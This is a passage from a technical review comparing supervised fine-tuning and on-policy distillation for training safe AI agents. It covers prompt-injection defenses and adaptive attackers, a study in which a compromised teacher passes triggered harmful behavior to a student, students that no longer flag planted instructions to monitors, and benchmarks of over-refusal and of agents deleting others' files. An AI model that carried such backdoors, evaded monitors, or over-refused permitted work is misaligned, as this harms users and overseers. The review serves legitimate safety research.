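The adaptive test used a separate attacker model trained against each defense, with ten attempts per example. SecOPD held the attacker to a 9.0% success rate, while Meta-SecAlign, which had looked fairly strong against fixed attacks, failed almost completely. SecOPD also preserved general ability. It averaged 88.1% across seven tests of usefulness, including AgentDojo without attacks, which matched the undefended model, while GRPO averaged 83.1%.

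The agent result is weaker than the text result. Nobody ran the adaptive attack on the agent tasks, and the text results show that a fixed attack can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Against the fixed attack, SecOPD beat Meta-SecAlign by about seven of the 949 test cases. It did better in the simulated bank and Slack workspace, and worse on travel and office tasks. GRPO had the lowest attack success rate, but its agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack.

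The SecOPD agent also completed the user's task less often under attack than the Meta-SecAlign agent did, 79.8% of the time against 90.7%. In the Slack tasks it completed 50.5%, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model. An agent that resists the attacker could still cause trouble if it loses track of its work after reading hostile text.

GRPO is the better comparison for judging whether token scores help, because it also trains on the student's own answers. SecOPD's advantage over GRPO on text tasks is consistent with the argument about half-right answers. But the GRPO run used a different mixture of planted instructions, and half its examples were clean tasks, so the runs differ in more than the feedback.

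A teacher that never sees the planted instruction also can't teach the student to report it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their student reasons as if the instruction weren't there, which could weaken monitors that look for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning.

The same limit would apply on the server. If a developer removed the other team's folder from the directory listing the teacher reads, the teacher would assign a low probability to any mention of that folder, so its scores would probably discourage both the delete command and the question to the owner.

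SecOPD's teacher is a copy of the student from before training. But in chat tests with harmful requests, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a compromised teacher can pass hidden harmful behavior to a clean student through its token scores, even while the student looks safer on ordinary tests (*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*).

### Training on repaired failures

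Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, combine parts of both approaches. Their method, FATE, starts from situations where the student itself went wrong, as on-policy training does, but the student learns from complete written corrections, as in SFT. Each round has six steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks. Automatic checks score each run from 0 to 1 on security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusal, and valid tool use.
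2. For each failed run, the same model reads the task, the run and the scores, and writes eight repaired runs.
3. The program resets the environment to its starting state, executes each repair and scores it again.
4. A filter drops repairs that score too low on usefulness, needless refusal or tool use. It then drops any repair that another one matches on all four scores and beats on at least one. A weighted score picks among the rest and penalizes a large weakness on any single goal.
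5. The model trains on the selected repairs with SFT.
6. Reinforcement learning continues the training with the same weighted score as the reward.

The updated agent then makes new mistakes, and the process starts again. The main experiments used two rounds.

The filter is meant to stop the agent from becoming safe by refusing everything. In one example, an agent had to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note, but it followed an instruction planted in the email. The selected repair used only the arrival time and updated the note. The filter rejects repairs that refuse the whole task, because they are secure but useless.

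The filter sets minimum scores for usefulness, refusal and tool use but not for security. Under the rule as Yin and colleagues write it, an unsafe repair could therefore reach the training data if all eight repairs were unsafe but otherwise acceptable.

They tested the agents on held-out tasks from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The table shows Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | User's task done under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
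|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| SFT on the failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| SFT on its own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE without the reinforcement learning step | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

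SFT on filtered repairs produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added 3 to 5 points on each measure. The outside model's repairs worked almost as well as the agent's own, which is surprising because the method is based on the idea that corrections should stay close to the student's own behavior. Filtering the repairs made a bigger difference than which model wrote them.

Yin and colleagues report that FATE cuts successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% "compared with strong baselines", but these headline figures match the reductions from the untrained model. The best competing defense, which restricts the tools an agent can use, held the attack success rate to 55.2%, only 1.2 points above FATE. FATE improved all five model families in the main test, yet between 47% and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Its results are much more convincing on harmful requests,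 where the best competing method still carried out 28.1%.

FATE is also less closely tied to the student's own situations than it seems. A repaired run starts again from the beginning, so in the server example it would show the agent asking before the first deletion, but not what to do once a folder is gone. DAgger would ask the teacher what to do at that point. FATE also trains the model to write the repair after reading its failed run and the scores, neither of which is available on a new task. The model therefore has to apply what it learned from correcting bad runs to avoiding them.

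### The missing comparison

No known study has trained the same agent with both methods from the same safe teacher and then counted its unsafe actions when it runs on its own. Shang et al. and Fu et al. compared the two methods only in chat. Slutzky et al. fine-tuned an agent but didn't test it in its own runs.

SecOPD comes closest. It and Meta-SecAlign start from the same model and the same base dataset, one learns from the student's own answers and the other from fixed written ones, and AgentDojo counts harmful tool calls in complete runs. But replacing one with the other changes several things at once:

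- **The text:** the student writes the training answers in SecOPD, while Meta-SecAlign uses answers prepared in advance.
- **The feedback:** SecOPD scores each token, and DPO compares whole answers.
- **The bad example:** DPO trains the model away from a written unsafe answer, which SFT on a safe teacher's trajectories doesn't include.

Neither method trained on tool calls, so the agent results show how far training on single replies carries over to tools. They don't show what happens when a teacher scores an agent's own long runs. The results would have been somewhat easier to interpret with an SFT arm that took the teacher's answers to the clean inputs and trained the student to give them after the attacked inputs. This data would have been easy to make, since the teacher was already available.

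FATE varies who writes the corrections and whether a filter checks them, but none of its experiments use token scores. Its results therefore support SFT on corrections to an agent's own failures, but don't show whether using a teacher's token scores on those failures would have worked better.

The figures can't be pooled across studies to fill the gap. On AgentDojo, without any defense, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against Peng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model and 81.2% of the time against Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, and the two studies used different test setups. On AgentHarm, Zhang and colleagues used the whole benchmark, while Yin and colleagues trained on one part and tested on another.

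All four studies also focus on refusing a harmful request, resisting an attacker or avoiding a hazard. None measures how often an agent with an ordinary task stops to ask before an irreversible step. Kang and colleagues mention one method that directly targets this behavior, *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents to get the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. It uses reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether SFT or OPD would better teach an agent to ask.

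## Which rare safety behaviors does each method keep?

A student may rarely ask before taking an irreversible step or report its own mistakes. These behaviors can be rare for three reasons, each requiring a different change to the training.

### Why a behavior is rare

The student may seldom choose a safe action in a situation it meets often. On the shared server, it reaches the backups in run after run but asks about them only once in a thousand times. Forward KL's initial push toward asking is about 99 times as strong as reverse KL's, so training with forward KL raises that rate faster. *D^2-OPD* (2026) chooses forward KL for this reason and warns against estimating it from the student's own samples. Each sampled "ask" would need a weight of 0.9/0.001 = 900 to make up for its rarity, so the estimate would be small in most batches and huge in a few. The paper instead sums over the teacher's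 most likely tokens at every prefix.

Reverse KL can also remove rare options that the student already had. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured reasoning, not safety, and found that the student's entropy under reverse KL jumped early in training and then fell almost to zero, while forward KL kept it stable. A student with almost no entropy almost always takes the same action in a given situation.

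The situation that calls for a safety behavior can itself be rare. If one clean-up run in 500 turns up another team's backups, 10,000 runs contain about 20 examples. At 8,000 tokens per run and 30 tokens per question, a teacher that always asked about the backups would write only 600 tokens of questions out of 80 million. In on-policy rollouts, a student that asks once in a thousand such situations has about a 2% chance of asking even once in those 20 runs. Neither method can reliably teach the behavior from so few examples, whichever KL direction it uses, so the developer has to build tasks that call for it. If half the tasks contain another team's backups, the same 10,000 runs supply 5,000 examples.

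More passes through the training data can partly make up for scarce prompts. Luo and colleagues studied a compromised teacher that answered harmful requests only when the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Only 10 training prompts, about 1% of the data, contained the trigger. A student of the same size, 3 billion parameters, showed almost none of this behavior after eight passes but answered about 67% of triggered test requests after 16. Two students smaller than their teachers still had not learned the behavior after 16 passes.

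Luo and colleagues trace the delay to how the program chooses which tokens to score. A token the teacher favors gets direct feedback only once the student samples it or ranks it among its 16 most likely tokens. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens grew slowly for eight passes and then quickly, and so did the behavior. A safe habit tied to rare prompts might follow the same course, so a developer who checked early could wrongly conclude that the student can't learn it.

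A recovery, such as reporting a deletion, is rare because the student needs it only after its own error. The choice of whose rollouts to use matters most for recoveries, since a safe teacher seldom makes the error. But on-policy training produces fewer examples as the student makes fewer errors. Suppose 5,000 rollouts reach the backups. A student that deletes them 99.9% of the time produces 4,995 histories in which it could practice reporting a deletion, while a student that deletes them 1% of the time produces 50. If deletions become rare before the student has learned to report them, the few that remain will go unreported. Under either method, staged histories that already contain a deletion continue to provide practice.

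The table applies this to five behaviors. Its entries are predictions from the gradients and the theory of compounding error, not results. They assume that the training tasks provoke the behavior.

| Behavior | Predicted for SFT on teacher trajectories | Predicted for OPD with forward KL | Predicted for OPD with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing at the outset | Learns it | Learns it | Learns it if the student already refuses sometimes |
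| Stopping midway | Learns to stop at hazards the teacher meets, less so after its own bad steps | Learns it if the teacher still stops after reading the student's history | Makes the next bad step less likely, but adds the stop slowly |
| Asking for confirmation | Learns it | Learns it fastest of the three where the student's own history differs from the teacher's | Very slow until the student asks now and then |
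| Never making a forbidden call | Learns it on the teacher's path, weakly elsewhere | Weak against an occasional violation | Strong against an occasional violation, slow against a habit |
| Recovering and reporting | Doesn't learn it unless someone stages the error | Learns it if the teacher reports errors it didn't make | Discourages a repeat of the error, but adds the report slowly |

### Where the safety signal sits

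Rare behaviors also take up few tokens, so SFT can dilute them. Suppose the student gives each of the teacher's routine tokens in an 8,000-token server run a probability of 0.95. Each token contributes a gradient of 0.05, for a total of about 400, compared with about 1 for the token that opens the question to the owner. Many of the small gradients cancel out, but those from the teacher's writing style tend to point in the same direction, so training can change the student's style more than its decisions.

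OPD with a prompted teacher has a similar problem, because the safety prompt changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. *EOPSA* found that about 8% of the tokens in a reasoning model's rollouts carried over 80% of the KL divergence between student and teacher. The paper classified these disagreements by comparing each model's most likely next token. A change from "The" to "But" counted as a turn toward refusal, and a change from "make" to "check" counted as a new concern with risk. Punctuation, common words and task-specific vocabulary counted as irrelevant, as did places where both models preferred the same token with different confidence. The irrelevant groups made up 71% of the high-KL tokens and 52% of their KL, so the 8% figure doesn't show how concentrated the safety signal is.

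EOPSA therefore trains only on safety-related tokens, which it identifies with a fixed word list. During training, this filter kept 1.5% of the tokens, which held 7.3% of the total KL. In an ablation, choosing tokens with the word list worked better than choosing those where the teacher and student disagreed most. With rollouts capped at 128 tokens and about 2% of tokens used for training, the student defended against 90.0% of harmful requests when the word list chose the tokens, 85.3% when they had the highest KL, and 80.4% when they were random.

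The next table gives the main results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. STAR-1 is SFT on safe answers from a stronger outside model, and plain self-distillation trains on every token of the student's rollouts.

| Training | Harmful requests defended | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score | Tokens trained on, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 | – |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3 | 362 |
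| Plain self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 654 |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9 | 797 |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 | 7 |

A method that used seven tokens per example beat methods that used hundreds. The comparison with STAR-1 changes the teacher and data as well as the method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed text. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint, as Fu and colleagues did.

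SafeSteer limits the training loss to certain tokens in the vocabulary rather than certain positions. Li and colleagues build its teacher by adding a vector, the "refusal direction", to the model's activations at one layer. This vector separates the model's internal responses to harmful requests from its responses to harmless ones. The altered model refuses almost everything. Li and colleagues have it write refusals to 160 harmless instructions, and at each position they find the 200 tokens whose probability the alteration raised most. The 50 tokens that appear most often in these sets become the safety vocabulary. Training then applies reverse KL only to those 50 tokens, at every position of the student's answers to 100 harmful requests.

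| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The gain is clear on the Qwen models and slight on the larger Llama model. All four models already blocked about 95% of attacks, so refusal was not rare for them and reverse KL could reach it. A comparison of KL directions on mathematics and coding favored reverse KL with every model, but it measured ability, so it can't show which direction is safer.

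The 50 tokens have to be the right ones. When the program chose them from text written by the unaltered Llama-3-8B, the list filled with paragraph breaks. Attack success on the JailbreakBench test rose from 1% to 75% because the student learned to add blank lines instead of refusing. An agent's safe actions would need a different list, since a question to a folder's owner would rarely include words like "illegal" or "unethical".

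### Refusing at the outset

At the first token of a reply, the prefix is only the request, whether the teacher or the student writes the reply. Training on the student's own text should therefore help little with refusals that start immediately, and more with refusals that have to come after a bad start. The chat results fit this prediction. Shang and colleagues' two students differed by well under a percentage point before further training, and OPSA's most consistent gain was against attacks that put the opening of a harmful answer into the model's reply.

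None of these experiments started from a student that never refuses, so they don't test whether reverse KL would struggle there.

### Stopping midway

An agent may find out that a task is harmful only after several steps. *EOPSA* tests a related situation in text. The untrained student starts an answer to a harmful request, the safety-prompted teacher finishes it, and a judge decides whether the whole answer is safe. The share of safe answers, which the paper calls the teacher rescue rate, fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. *EOPSA* concludes that the teacher's scores late in an answer are unreliable and teach the student badly.

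The rescue rate also falls because the judge reads the student's part as well as the teacher's. If the student has already given dangerous instructions, the answer fails even when the teacher stops at once. A low rescue rate can therefore mean that the teacher continues the unsafe behavior or that the harm was already done. In the server example, the teacher might keep deleting, or it might stop when the folder is already gone. Only a teacher that stops can still teach the student to stop.

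EOPSA's remedy is to cap the length of rollouts. Every 50 steps, it measures the rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and sets the cap to the longest length at which the rate is at least 75%. In one run, the cap started at 128 and rose to 1,024 at step 50. Without the token filter, this schedule defended against 86.1% of harmful requests, about one point more than the best fixed length (85.1% at 512 tokens). Fixed lengths of 32 and 1,024 tokens gave 80.3% and 82.8%.

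For an agent, such a cap has the same drawback as TurnOPD's limit, because a student whose rollouts end early never practices stopping at a late hazard. The paper also measured the opposite handover, with the student continuing a safe beginning written by the teacher. Longer teacher beginnings led to safer endings, which suggests a compromise where the teacher writes the early turns and the student writes those around the hazard. The experiments described so far didn't test this compromise on agents that have to stop partway, and the models trained on AgentAlign's data showed little sign of having learned to do so.

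### Asking for confirmation

Asking is the clearest example of an action the student almost never takes, but none of the experiments described so far tested the table's predictions for it.

*UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that supplies missing actions, though on ordinary tasks. The program measures the teacher's uncertainty about each action the student proposes. If the uncertainty is high compared with recent turns, the program discards the student's action, runs one sampled from the teacher, and uses SFT to train the student to copy it. On other turns, the program runs the student's action and trains with reverse KL. The teacher steps in less often as training goes on.

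On the teacher's turns, minimizing the usual OPD loss would push the student away from the teacher, because the loss averaged over actions the teacher samples equals the negative forward KL. SFT on the same actions lowers the forward KL instead.

If the student proposed deleting the server's backups, the safe teacher would have low confidence in that action and would probably send the owner a question instead. The student would then see the question, the owner's answer and the rest of the run, none of which its own rollouts would contain. In the paper's tests, UOPD improved on plain OPD's scores in the WebShop simulation by up to a relative 15.8%. The method depends on the teacher having low confidence in harmful actions, so it would not stop the deletion if the teacher's confidence were high.

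### Never making a forbidden call

Reverse KL is naturally suited to prohibitions because it penalizes an occasional violation more strongly than forward KL does. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) tested prohibitions that a company might write into a model's instructions, such as not revealing private data or the definitions of the tools it can use. SFT on compliant examples does discourage violations, since raising the probability of a safe token lowers the probability of every alternative at the same prefix, but it does this only along the path that the compliant example takes. *DUET* therefore goes too far when it argues that SFT suits this task badly because compliant examples never contain the forbidden text.

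DUET uses two copies of one teacher, both of which read the student's answer. One copy sees the prohibition, and the other doesn't. The training works as follows:

1. At each token, the program measures how much the two copies disagree. They share the same weights, so the disagreement comes from the difference in their instructions.
2. It keeps the 10% of tokens with the most disagreement, along with two neighbors on each side.
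3. At those tokens, training pulls the student toward the copy that knows the rule and away from tokens that the other copy prefers. It also pulls the student toward an exaggerated target, which extends the difference between the copies further in the direction of the rule.
4. On harmless requests, training keeps the student close to the copy that knows the rule, at every token.

The tests included 600 requests that invite a violation and 100 harmless ones. The students were Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their teachers were larger models from the same families.

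| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, rule obeyed | Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless request answered | Qwen3-1.7B, rule obeyed | Qwen3-1.7B, harmless request answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 79% | 46.8% | 86% |
| Plain OPD, forward KL | 51.0% | 87% | 81.3% | 84% |
| Plain OPD, reverse KL | 54.8% | 91% | 81.0% | 88% |
| DUET | 72.3% | 93% | 83.8% | 88% |
| DUET's losses on text the teacher wrote | 58.3% | 90% | – | – |

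DUET beats plain OPD by a large margin with the older model and by under 3 points with the newer one. The predicted advantage of reverse KL is small on one model and absent on the other.

The last row is the most useful for comparing the two families of method, because only the author of the training text changes. Switching from the student's text to the teacher's lowered obedience by 14 points. The result comes from one pair of models and a test that Li and colleagues built. DUET's loss functions also depend on finding places where the student goes wrong, which teacher-written text seldom contains, so the experiment probably overstates how much obedience would drop with an ordinary training objective.

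Discarding tokens where the two copies agree also helps when the student's text has corrupted the teacher's predictions. After several deletions on the server, a copy with the rule and a copy without it might both predict another deletion. DUET would drop that token and avoid a misleading score, but the student would get no correction there.

DUET tests what a model writes in a reply. Revealing a tool's parameters is a different violation from calling the tool, so the prediction for forbidden calls is still open. It is also hard to verify that an agent never makes a forbidden call. If an agent made none in 600 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. When the rule is simple, a permission check that blocks the call gives a firmer guarantee than either training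 method.

### Recovering and reporting

Once the folder is gone, the student needs an example of how to report the loss. Forward KL or a continuation written by the teacher should supply one, if the teacher admits errors it finds in its own history.

The closest evidence from agents is Zhang and colleagues' controlled study in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They kept both models fixed and let the teacher replace exactly one of the student's actions. Task success rose from about 14% to 26% when the teacher replaced an action it had low confidence in, but only to 16% when it replaced an action at a random turn. After the replacement of a low-confidence action, the student also returned less often to places it had already visited.

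A single correction can therefore put a student back on course, and its timing matters. But the teacher acts before the student's bad action takes effect, so the student practices continuing from a corrected state and gets little practice at cleaning up after damage. As with SAGE-OPD, a repetitive history could also make the teacher too confident to step in. The takeovers that R2S uses to repair a teacher's scores start from the student's own states, and a developer could train the student on takeovers that include reporting the error.

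### The cost of too much caution

An agent can pass every test above by refusing to act, so training also has to keep it doing harmless tasks. OPSA gives its teacher a separate instruction for harmless requests. In DUET, a quarter of the training examples are harmless requests. Without the loss on those examples, the share of harmless requests that the student answered fell from 93% to 62%. Its obedience to the prohibitions hardly changed, at 73.0%, so a test of violations alone would not have shown the drop.

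SafeSteer and EOPSA train only on harmful requests and try to limit the side effects by changing fewer tokens. EOPSA still raised the share of harmless requests refused, from 0.2% to 6.2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 1.4% to 14.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation. The increase for the DeepSeek model was smaller than with STAR-1's supervised fine-tuning, which raised its rate to 29.2%. SafeSteer's published comparisons measure helpfulness on ordinary instructions but include no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

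An agent that fails a task isn't necessarily too cautious, since it may lack the skill. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) defines over-refusal to separate the two. The agent must have failed to complete an authorized task. At some step where an available safe action could still have led to success, it must have refused, stopped, given a useless fallback or avoided that action. The record of the run must also show that the agent misjudged safety or permission. A wrong argument in a tool call counts as ordinary failure.

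Their benchmark turns each harmful workflow into four versions with the same tools: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. On the server, deleting the user's own folder named "production-backup" would be permitted work that looks risky, and deleting another team's folder named "tmp" would be forbidden work that looks routine.

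| Agent | Completes permitted work that looks risky | Avoids harm on forbidden work that looks routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

Low scores in the completion column can reflect lack of skill as well as over-refusal. The two Qwen rows help separate these causes. A version of Qwen with weakened refusals completed 90.2% of the risky-looking tasks, so most of the ordinary version's failures probably came from caution. SmolLM3-3B, a much smaller model, more likely failed for lack of skill, since it handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly.

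Under this definition, an agent over-refuses if the user has already authorized the deletion and it asks again and never finishes. If nobody has established who owns the folder, asking is the safe action and lets the task continue. A training set for this behavior therefore needs both cases, with the same tools and similar folder names, so that the student learns to ask because ownership is unclear and not because the request mentions deletion. Yang and colleagues found that evidence gathered during the run can improve both task completion and safety. A small added model that revised the agent's reasoning just before each action raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by 18.2 points on average across ten agents, and raised safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points.
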